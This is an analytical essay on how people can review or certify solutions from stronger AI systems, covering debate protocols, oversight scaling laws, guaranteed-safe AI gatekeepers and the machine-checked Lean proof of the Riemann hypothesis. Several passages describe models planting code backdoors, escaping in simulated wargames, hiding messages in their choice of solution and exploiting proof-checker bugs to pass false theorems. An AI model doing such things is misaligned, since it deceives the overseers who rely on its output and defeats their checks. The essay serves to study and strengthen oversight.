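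Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the rules of debate. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If neither of them can locate a problem, Bob wins. Alice therefore gains nothing from subclaims that nobody can assess, because Bob can give them low probabilities and she can't show that he is wrong. Their main theorem is that an honest Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can win on average when she is dishonest.

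Under these rules, Alice can lose even with a correct argument. Suppose a conclusion needs all of 100 independent subclaims. If each has a 99.9% probability of being true, the conclusion holds with a probability of about 90%. At 99% each, that probability falls to about 37%. Alice may be unable to show that 99% is too low for any particular subclaim, even if all of them are true. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. Code with many overlapping tests can meet that condition because the case for it doesn't depend on any single test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some correct arguments will lose, because the rules don't separate true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities,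 which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

The theorem also assumes that people judge the final small claims correctly, and the evidence on human judges is mixed. Kirchner and colleagues cite a study in which debates between people did not help time-limited judges. But several experiments found that judges do better when they hear two opposing models than when they question a single model that may be defending a wrong answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews that work and an experiment in which each person saw only one step of an argument. The participants caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

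### When the overseer is weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, taken from a public leaderboard. A player rated 400 points below an opponent has about a one in eleven chance of winning a direct contest. The researchers then fitted lines relating general ability to skill at each game and projected how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher.

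| Game | The overseer's task | Side that gains more from greater ability | Projected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behavior in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

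A judge guessing at random in Debate is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The projections already account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, and Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result.

The results in the third column are more encouraging. In three of the games, greater ability helped the overseer more than its opponent, so AI overseers that improve along with the systems they watch could keep up. Human reviewers don't improve that fast, so they fall further behind. Nested oversight puts models between the person and the system, but people would have to trust those models and would no longer be reviewing the solution themselves.

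The code game also offers some evidence against the prediction that stronger optimizers produce better-disguised exploits. Stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, but those backdoors were no harder for the overseer to spot. But the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people, because they only had to pass automated tests in a short program. The 10.0% is also a projection. Among the models that actually played, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. All the overseers were language models, and the attackers behaved deceptively because their prompts told them to. These results are a rough guide to the direction of the trend and weak evidence of how well a human reviewer would do.

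### Rewriting finished solutions

Reviewers of a finished proof have an advantage, because an AI system can rewrite the proof and a machine can confirm that the new version still proves the same statement. *Par for the Proof* (Rao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to shorten 60 Lean proofs and make them faster to check, with a limit of $3 of AI use per proof. A language model proposed rewrites, and Lean compiled and measured each one. The model could not change the theorem's statement, and the system kept a rewrite only if it beat the best version so far. On average, the proofs became 80% shorter and took 83% less computation to check, at a cost of $2.83 each. Long proofs of competition problems shrank by 96%, and proofs from a physics library by 69%.

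Some of the earlier complaints about machine-written proofs are therefore about first drafts. An optimizer that stops at the first proof that passes the checker leaves in a lot that a second pass can easily remove. But an 80% reduction isn't nearly enough for the largest proofs. It would still leave the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 2.6 million lines.

A shorter proof is also not always clearer. One way to shorten a Lean proof is to replace several explicit steps with a single command that makes Lean search for the rest. This saves the reader time if the steps were routine, but otherwise it removes the explanation. Lean still records the goal before and after each step, so a reader with the right tools can inspect any point in the argument. Rao and colleagues scored proofs on length, checking time and compatibility with other versions of Lean. They mention an earlier system, ImProver,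 that could also rewrite proofs for readability.

People have also asked AI models for clearer prose. After OpenAI released its mathematical papers in October 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on the social network Mathstodon, quoted a blogger who said that most of them were hard to read, even for experts. The blogger added that a colleague had asked Claude for a better-written version of one paper and had got it, and wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. This is one anecdote, but the rewrite seems to have taken little effort.

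Formalizing a proof can also simplify it. A comment on *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on a blog about computational complexity, recalls a talk by Tao about a collaborative Lean project. The original proof used a heavyweight theorem that nobody had yet formalized, so a contributor looked for a way to avoid it and found a simpler argument.

### Reading the explanation instead of the solution

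One objection to all these methods is that the reader reviews an explanation instead of the solution. The explanation might be clear and correct but describe something other than the solution. How much this matters depends on whether the explanation can replace the solution.

A readable proof of a theorem can often replace an unreadable one, even if the two use different arguments, as long as both establish the same statement. The researcher who replaced seven pages of AI proof with two no longer needed the original. When the readable version is in prose and the verified one is in Lean, someone still has to confirm that they state the same theorem.

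A program is different because people run it, and a clear account of what it does offers no protection if it also does something else. A developer can ask for a readable rewrite, review it, and then either run it in place of the original or keep the faster original once a machine has proved that the two always behave alike. Either way, the program that runs behaves like the version people reviewed. In Kim and Lee's experiment, the requirement was weaker, since the faithful translator only had to reproduce the final answer.

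When no replacement is available, a reader can still test the explanation's claims. Zhang and colleagues accept that a model's explanation need not describe how the model reached its answer, and test only whether the explanation's content passes checks. In their scheme, a person questions parts of the argument. Each passed check adds evidence, and a failed check ends the review. They prove an upper bound on the probability of ever accepting a false claim, whatever strategy the model uses. Using the bound requires knowing how likely each check is to expose a false claim, which varies enormously between tasks.

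One of their examples is a conference schedule. If it has to meet 1,000 requirements and violates one, checking a random requirement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the conflict. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 3,000 random checks, three times the work of going through the whole list once. It is far easier to test whether two large matrices A and B multiply to give C. The reader picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so five checks, each with a new random list, all miss the error with a probability of at most 1 in 32. Spot checks work well when a single flaw affects much of what the reader might sample, but a gap exploit in one line of a long solution is more like the single violation in the schedule.

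More checks also give a reviewer more chances to wrongly reject a correct solution. A reviewer who does each check correctly 98% of the time would complete 50 checks without an error in only 36% of reviews. Zhang and colleagues find conditions under which several small checks are reliable and one large check requiring the same total effort is not, but they had to assume how demanding each check is for a person, and their simulations used a second language model as the reviewer.

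The limited evidence on people suggests that explanations can save reviewers time and still make them miss a larger share of errors. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking study in which explanations from language models made people faster but led them to accept convincingly wrong answers.

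## The view that people should audit specifications, not outputs

On this view, people should spend their time reviewing the specification and let a machine check that each solution meets it. They don't need to read the solutions, so it doesn't matter if a stronger optimizer writes longer or stranger ones or explains them misleadingly. Acceptance doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the solution, but it does require that the specification be right and the machine's check be sound.

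### A gate that opens only for proofs

Guaranteed-safe AI applies this idea to AI systems that act in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier supplies a guarantee, ideally a formal proof, that the system or its output meets the specification relative to the world model.

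An output takes effect only after the verifier approves it. How the AI system produced the output is irrelevant, and the system itself can be impossible to interpret.

Let W(a) be the set of outcomes the world model allows if output a takes effect, and let S be the set of acceptable outcomes. The strictest guarantee is a proof that W(a) ⊆ S. If part of the surroundings is unpredictable, such as what a person will do next, W(a) can include every possibility. A larger W(a) makes a proof harder to find, but the guarantee holds as long as W(a) contains what actually happens. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability of an unacceptable outcome.

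In one of their examples, an AI system translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the two programs to behave equivalently and the Rust version to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model states which inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can do. People would read those two documents and would not have to read the Rust code.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets the specification over those steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90%.

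People may be able to audit specifications because describing a problem is often simpler than solving it. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to be easier to interpret than capable AI systems for the same reason, though they call this an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain.

Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, describes a gatekeeper that stands between a powerful AI system and the world. The system can do any computation, but it has to submit a proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper blocks every solution whose proof fails a simple check that takes little computation. Omohundro insists on proofs because he thinks powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit every vulnerability, so a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe. For a DNA-synthesis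 machine, for example, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would only confirm that a requested sequence is on the list, without having to work out whether it is dangerous.

Nora Ammann, another co-author, emphasizes that the specification is explicit, so many people can inspect and dispute it. Ammann also points out that if a specification allows many solutions, an AI system could hide a message in its choice among them. If k solutions qualify and the system can also decline to answer, its choice can carry up to log₂(k + 1) bits. Ammann would therefore ask for a second proof, showing that no other solution qualifies, which reduces the limit to one bit. Where that proof is too demanding, a bound on the information in the choice would be a weaker substitute.

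The full sorting specification allows only one output for each input, because a list of numbers has only one sorted rearrangement, but countless different programs produce that output. Having only one solution doesn't help if the specification is wrong, since that solution may be one that nobody wanted.

### What people would still read

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Three of the levels depend on people reading something:

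| Component | Range of levels | Level | What people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | 3 | Experts fully audit the model, which machine learning may have helped to generate |
| Safety specification | 0 to 7 | 5 | People audit all the parts from which an AI system builds the specification |
| Verifier | 0 to 10 | 10 | The proof is short enough for people to read, understand and check |

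Having a pool of people judge the system directly ranks much lower, at level 1 for specifications, just above having no specification.

Auditing the parts of a specification is less work than auditing the whole, but it can miss mistakes in how the parts fit together, such as the swapped quantifiers in Flyspeck's statement.

A level 9 verifier provides a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which can be a formal proof that the probability is zero relative to the world model. Level 10 adds the requirement that people can read the proof. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues say that level 9 is enough when the guarantee is a formal proof. They reason that a proof is much harder to find than to recognize. Each step in a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program of a few hundred lines, short enough for people to write and understand, can check every step.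 If the program is correct and the rules are sound, the conclusion holds however long the proof is, even if nobody understands why it works.

The argument for auditing specifications is a good one about checking, since a person who went through the proof's steps would only repeat, less reliably, what the machine had already done. But people who read a proof sometimes notice that the theorem holds for a silly reason and that its statement must be wrong. Unlike an unreadable level 9 proof, a level 10 proof gives them a second chance to catch a gap that the specification audit missed, so whether level 9 is enough depends on how good the audit was.

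### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis without reading the proof

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 is the clearest test so far of accepting a solution that nobody has read. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the proof contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Maier notes that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end, and that Alpöge admitted to not having mastered large parts of it.

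The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, using four criteria that Buzzard had set out on Xena eight days before the release. The formal statement had to be correct, the code had to compile, the code had to prove that statement, and the proof had to be valid rather than the product of a bug in the checker.

Only the statement needed human judgment. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Mathlib's version, which is one sentence long. In ordinary notation, it covers every complex number s such that

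- ζ(s) = 0, where ζ is the Riemann zeta function,
- s is not equal to −2(n + 1) for any n in ℕ, and
- s ≠ 1,

and it asserts that the real part of every such s is 1/2.

An auditor would check the two exclusions carefully, because excluding too much would weaken the theorem. In Lean, ℕ includes zero, a convention that made the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem incorrect. Here the "+ 1" accounts for it, so the excluded numbers are −2, −4, −6 and so on, the "trivial" zeros that the hypothesis has always left out. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean assigns every function a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point too. The auditor would also check the fraction. Lean evaluates 1/2 as 0 if the numbers are whole numbers, but the real part of s is a real number, so 1/2 means one half.

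The statement also depends on how Mathlib defines ζ. An auditor can read the theorems Mathlib contains about ζ instead of untangling the definition. They show that the function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Away from 1, only one function has both properties. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that formalized the zeta function and the statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib. The paper appeared more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have tailored the statement to the proof.

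Machines compiled the code, but compiling a Lean proof can do damage before anyone has checked it, because Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation. Buzzard kept Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. Volunteers compiled the Riemann proof and exported the result as inert data, which the final checks used. Dozens of people obtained the same export file.

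The code also had to prove exactly Mathlib's statement. An author could redefine the zeta function somewhere in the 17 million lines and leave the final theorem looking the same. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and gives the statement without a proof. Two programs, Comparator and a mode of a checker called con-leche, compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found an exact match. Someone auditing the result can read the short file and ignore the library.

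An author can also cheat by assuming the result, since Lean lets people add new axioms or leave a proof blank by writing "sorry". Alpöge's five main theorems are the Riemann hypothesis, its analogue for Dirichlet L-functions, and three others. Sutherland listed everything these theorems assume and found only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice.

Sutherland ran most of the checks within hours of the announcement:

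| Check | Result | Finished on November 20 (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| Recheck every file with Lean's official kernel | No rejections | About 18:17 |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda, an independent checker | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | 19:05 |
| Check the exported proof with con-leche | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | 21:19 |
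| Compare all five statements with the short file | Exact match | 21:19 |
| Check every file with lean4lean, another checker | Accepted, five files only after Sutherland raised a step limit | About 21:55 |

Maier reports that on the morning of November 22, the official kernel and the last stage of the official Comparator run were still working through the exported proof in a single thread. The versions of con-leche and the related checker con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof because they didn't support one type of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche supported that type. Declining is the right way for a checker to fail, since it delays verification but doesn't let a false theorem through.

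Torres recounts that on the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft and had reported them. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and its correctness was still unsettled, whereas machine checking took a day to verify the other proof's 17 million lines.

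A Lean certificate covers only the theorem, but when a paper comes with Lean code, readers may assume that the machine checked the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that this assumption can be wrong. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean can depart from the written argument until it finds something that compiles. They found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The theorem can still be right, since any valid proof of the correct statement will do, but someone who checks the paper is reviewing a different argument from the one Lean accepted. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than deciding whether a program halts. This is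 a worst-case result, but it is a reason to have people read the formal statement themselves.

Alpöge's proof had no written version to cause this confusion, but people have since begun to write one. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is an unfinished 265-page guide, drafted with several AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, which it doesn't prove.

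### What people still have to trust

The case for level 9 assumes a checker small enough for people to understand completely. Lean's kernel does much more than such a checker, and the bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 showed that it could accept a false theorem. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, traces the bug to nested types, such as a type of trees that each contain a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a type by generating an auxiliary one. If the original had a parameter that its contents never mentioned, the parameter dropped out of the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. A nonsensical value in that position was enough to derive a contradiction. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

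Nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the report about the kernel. The false proof passed an out-of-date copy of nanoda that still had the bug. Ramana Kumar, who had produced the proof with AI assistance, thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

The episode shows that independent checkers give less protection against an optimizer than against accidental errors. If two checkers each wrongly accept one accidentally faulty proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both should accept only one in a million. But an optimizer that searches for whatever passes both checkers needs to find only one proof that exploits a bug in each, however rare such proofs are.

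Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel contains too much. Isabelle builds complicated types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake in that work cannot introduce a contradiction. Building them this way is laborious, which is why designers are tempted to put them in the kernel instead. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. De Moura soon reported a similar case. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find several more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This is evidence that a second checker is useful, but the number of mistakes also supports Paulson's complaint about the size of the kernel.

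A more complete answer is to prove that a checker has no such bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, each Lean statement stands for a set, and a proof of it stands for an element of that set. A contradiction stands for the empty set, which has no elements, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. The proof addresses the existence problem directly because it covers every possible input, including any that a very strong optimizer might find.

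Some assumptions remain, and they are fairly specific:

- Set theory has to be consistent. No proof can remove every assumption of this kind, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. Mathematicians already rely on set theory, though Lean needs a somewhat stronger version. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 translation of a closely related system into set theory, which required additional axioms about very large infinite sets.
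- Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a kernel bug could in principle have let through a faulty one. For that to matter, con-leche would need a flaw of its own, and the proof that it has none would need to have exploited the bug.
- The compiler and the software that runs con-leche could have faults. The bug that Trail of Bits used for its bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was of this kind, in a function for cutting up strings of text rather than in the kernel. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the result, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to recur in Rust's.

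The checks in the Riemann case may also not be fully independent, because Claude helped find the proof, wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, and ran Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks. An AI system trying to deceive people would have had access to several layers of the defense. But people wrote some of the checkers, others repeated the compilation, and Sutherland published the exported proof so that anyone can check it with their own software.

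There is little sign so far that AI systems attack checkers unprompted. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports having seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. Still, Breitner thought that only verified checkers would really solve the problem, because bugs were still turning up so quickly in 2026. A public test site for Lean checkers now lists 36.

### Machine time and human time

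Let p be a solution, and let d be its specification together with every definition the specification needs that nobody has yet vetted. When people review outputs, the time they spend grows with the length of p, but when they audit specifications, it grows with the length of d, and only machine time grows with p. If many solutions answer the same specification, people audit d once.

The Riemann proof soon provided a good test of this view. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, released a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. A second edition, meant to be more readable, has about 300,000 lines. The five theorems are identical to Alpöge's, as Rubinstein points out, so nobody had to audit the statements again. Machines did have to check the new proof from the beginning, and six kernels accepted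 the shorter edition in a five-hour run.

Machine checking is practical at this scale. Con-leche took about 3.5 thread-hours (running time multiplied by the number of threads) to check the original Riemann proof, and nanoda took 37. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib, 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, or 0.2 thread-hours. The Riemann proof has about seven times as many lines and took about 16 times as many thread-hours, which suggests that machine time can rise faster than length. The comparison is rough because the computers may have differed and threads are idle some of the time.

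A proof's length doesn't precisely measure machine time, because one line can require an enormous calculation from the kernel. That is why five files in the Riemann proof exceeded lean4lean's step limit. De Moura also warns that the current method for running external checkers won't work for the largest collections of proofs. One already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. These engineering problems don't require people to read more.

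The specifications took more human work than their length suggests. The Riemann hypothesis takes one sentence to state because Mathlib already contained the zeta function and everything it depends on. According to Hales, the library has more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, from over 700 contributors. People can now state other theorems using only those definitions, but some statements need thousands of lines of new ones.

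Dalrymple and colleagues expect similar savings for guaranteed-safe AI. Testing each new AI system thoroughly takes about as much work as testing the last one, which gives developers a reason to cut corners. Once people have good specifications and scalable methods for verifying systems against them, checking another system should take much less work.

If an audit misses a gap in a specification, that gap can let through any flawed solution later checked against the specification. Reviewing every solution gives readers another chance to notice the gap each time.

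Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a safety specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable when an AI system is good at optimizing and planning. They also rule out open-ended goals, for which a higher score is always possible, so that a system can satisfy the specification completely and has no reason to go further. This reduces the search for extreme solutions, but a system can still fully satisfy a flawed specification in a way nobody wanted. A stronger optimizer doesn't make the specification longer, but people may need the audit to miss fewer flaws, which takes more of their time.

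## Evidence from proofs

Formal proofs offer the best test so far of whether stronger optimizers make their solutions harder to review, because people and AI systems have both written many of them in the same language, Lean. Lean has accepted all of these proofs, so any difficulty in reading them comes from how they are written, not from invalid steps. Three studies from late 2026 found that AI-written Lean proofs were longer or more repetitive than human ones. None of the studies timed readers, and the differences could have several causes besides the strength of the AI system.

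### Repeated steps that nobody named

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 projects, drawn at random from the 524 in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, with Mathlib, two human research projects and three smaller AI-written collections. It measures proof terms, the fully spelled-out form of a proof that Lean's kernel checks.

An author can shorten a proof by naming a repeated piece. If the piece has s steps and the proof uses it u times, naming it avoids (u − 1)s repeated steps and adds about u + 1 steps. Naming a piece that occurs only once makes the proof slightly longer.

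For each proof, Aryal computed three sizes:

- S is the size with every piece written out in full wherever the proof uses it.
- A is the size using only those of the author's named pieces that save space.
- G is the size if someone named every repeated piece worth naming.

The available compression is log₂(S/G), and the author realizes log₂(S/A) of it. If S is 800, A is 400 and G is 200, the author has halved the proof once when it was possible to halve it twice, and so has realized 50% of the available compression. Aryal added up both quantities over all the proofs in a collection and divided the total realized by the total available.

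| Collection | Written by | Available compression realized | Proofs made longer by their named pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 73% | 13% |
| Two research projects | People | 61% | 26% |
| OpenAI's library | AI | 31% | 40% |
| Sphere packing | AI | 14% | 50% |
| Putnam competition, 2025 | AI | 30% | 67% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | AI | 33% | 55% |

Part of the gap comes from automation. Lean has commands that solve routine goals automatically and write long, repetitive certificates into the proof term. A reader of the file sees only the command, and authors cannot name pieces inside a certificate. Such commands appear in 21% of OpenAI's proofs and 4% of Mathlib's. Among proofs without them, OpenAI's realize 55% of the available compression, compared with 86% for Mathlib's and 82% for those from the human research projects.

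The remaining gap makes little difference to length. Aryal's averages imply that naming every repeated piece worth naming would make a typical OpenAI proof about 5% shorter. Removing the names that save no space as well would bring the total saving to about 10%, compared with about 2% in Mathlib. Rao and colleagues cut the proofs in their competition by 80%, which suggests that most of the excess in a first draft is not repetition of this kind. But Aryal's method recognizes only identical pieces, so it misses general lemmas that an author applies to several different cases. Such lemmas often make a long argument manageable.

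Even when a name saves no space, it can show the reader what the next few steps are for. In Mathlib, 74% of the named pieces inside proofs occur only once. Adding such names makes AI proofs longer by Aryal's measure, but it might also make some of them easier to follow.

Aryal also has some evidence on whether AI proofs use unfamiliar methods. OpenAI's code was harder for a simple language model trained on Mathlib to predict than Mathlib's code was, at 7.00 bits per token against 5.15, where a token is a word, number or symbol. But human research code scored 6.67, and about three quarters of the gap between OpenAI and Mathlib came from names. Proof terms can be compared without counting names. The mix of steps in OpenAI's proofs was 5.8 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of the library. With each automated certificate counted as a single step, it was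 still 3.7 times as far, while human research code was barely farther than the random samples. This fits the prediction that reviewers will meet unfamiliar reasoning. However, Aryal did not compare steps within subject areas, and the most distinctive steps were chains of inequalities, which some subjects need more than others.

### Longer proofs in AI-written libraries

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) found similar differences between whole libraries. It compared Mathlib and two other human-written libraries with four AI-generated ones. One measure was the number of inline claims, which are intermediate facts proved inside a larger proof, where no other proof can use them.

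| Measure | Human-written libraries | AI-generated libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21 to 0.64 | 0.81 to 3.22 |
| Median proof length, in tokens | 10 to 17 | 22 to 49 |
| Median statement length, in tokens | 31 to 35 | 44 to 49 |
| Declarations that other files cannot use | 1% to 4% | 14% to 37% |
| Text in declarations used exactly once | 31% to 43% | 37% to 61% |

A 49-token proof is only a few lines long, so a typical entry in any of these libraries would not take long to read. The number of entries is a bigger obstacle. Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, has 366,101 declarations, 44% more than Mathlib. The last two rows also affect the total reading time, because understanding a lemma saves a reader time only if the lemma comes up again.

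Asher and Pellegrino call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI tools drafted some of it, and AI-generated if AI systems wrote it with little or no line-by-line human review. The comparison is therefore partly between reviewed and unreviewed work, and some of the gap may come from fixes that authors made because reviewers asked for them.

A proof's purpose also matters. The one-off proofs that Mathlib's community archives outside the main library have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, which is within the AI range. People who want a particular theorem and don't expect anyone to build on it seem to write much as the AI systems do. But only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are closed to other files, so purpose doesn't explain the difference on that measure. Subject matter is unlikely to explain everything either. CSLib, a human-written library, has 0.31 inline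 claims per theorem, while an AI-generated library on the same subject has 1.61, though the two also differ in size and aim.

The largest reported difference in length comes from a study of "compression debt", the extent to which authors write a proof out in full instead of splitting it into named lemmas that others can use. According to Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written summary, the study compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and found that, for statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about twenty times as long. Human authors and agents were both less likely to build on theorems with a lot of compression debt, the kind the agents tended to write. Maintenance shortened human proofs by only a few percent over several years, so it is unlikely that AI proofs are longer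 merely because people have had less time to tidy them.

In Aryal's figures, by contrast, the median OpenAI theorem took 27 steps and the median theorem in the human research projects took 29. Those medians include every small lemma in a project, whereas the compression-debt study looked at main theorems. Most proofs in a project can be of ordinary length even if the main ones are enormous. Matching theorems by statement length also does little to match them by difficulty, as Fermat's Last Theorem shows. If the agents were proving harder theorems, some of the extra length would be unavoidable.

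### AI systems compared with each other

All three studies mainly compare AI with people. Finding out whether strength is the cause would require comparing weaker AI systems with stronger ones, and there is little evidence of that kind.

The proofs in Aryal's smaller AI-written collections come from earlier systems that solved competition problems or formalized known theorems, whereas OpenAI's model solved open research problems and is probably stronger. If strength made proofs more wasteful, OpenAI's should be the worst, but they realize about the same share of the available compression as the competition proofs and more than the sphere-packing proofs. Of the four AI collections, OpenAI's proofs are also the least likely to contain names that make the proof longer. However, the systems had different tasks, and many of the older proofs no longer compiled, which left only 29 from the Olympiad.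 This rough comparison doesn't support the idea that strength makes proofs more wasteful, but it can't rule it out.

A comparison over a longer period suggests instead that stronger provers write longer proofs. Aryal notes that more than a third of the proofs by the first language-model prover for Lean, in 2021, were shorter than Mathlib's own, while recent provers often write correct but long proofs. The difficulty of the theorems could also explain this, since the 2021 system could prove only fairly easy ones.

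The only direct evidence from readers comes from an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues on grade-school math, in which training a model further for correct answers alone made its solutions harder for people to judge. It isolated the effect of training better than any of the Lean studies do. But it involved informal solutions and 45-second judgments, which are very different from a mathematician working through a research proof.

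Length is also a poor measure of a reader's experience, because a proof can get shorter by leaving out explanation. In a 1980s doctoral thesis, Letovsky studied comprehension more directly by analyzing transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software. Researchers could similarly record mathematicians thinking aloud as they read proofs of one theorem by weaker and stronger systems. If some of the proofs contained deliberate gaps, the researchers could measure how often readers missed them as well as how long they took.

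### How much of the length was necessary

The longest AI proofs came from systems whose developers did not select for clarity, so the length of those proofs is weak evidence of how short a strong optimizer could make them.

Alpöge told Futurism in November 2026 that most of the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis was probably unnecessary. The proof had 17,507,967 lines on November 20 and 13,737,791 after volunteers had trimmed it for six days, a reduction of about a fifth (Dehaye 2026, *News from the front lines of AI disruption*). Sernau rewrote the proof in 76,000 lines, so at least 99.5% of the original text was unnecessary. Counts of the more readable edition vary, and Dehaye gives 478,000 lines for the version the volunteers imported.

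In this case, a strong AI system helped produce both the longest and the shortest versions of the proof. The system's strength made the proof possible, but most of the length came from stopping at a version that compiled. Even so, reading 76,000 lines at a line a minute would take one person nearly 160 eight-hour days.

Further shortening has been slow. By November 27, volunteers had merged more than 2,000 changes into the readable edition, but it remained at about 480,000 lines. The number of declarations that the final theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye, a mathematician who worked on the zeta function about fifteen years ago, thinks a bigger step is needed to get any further, and doesn't find the new proof elegant. The easy cuts to a proof may run out well before a specialist would choose to read it.

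Math Inc's formal proof of the 24-dimensional sphere-packing theorem followed a similar course on a smaller scale, with pruning reducing it from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. The human-written paper that first proved the theorem is 17 pages long, although it relies on earlier work that a formal proof has to include. Readers who want to understand the theorem can read the paper instead of the Lean code, but a theorem that only an AI system has proved may have no such paper.

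### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

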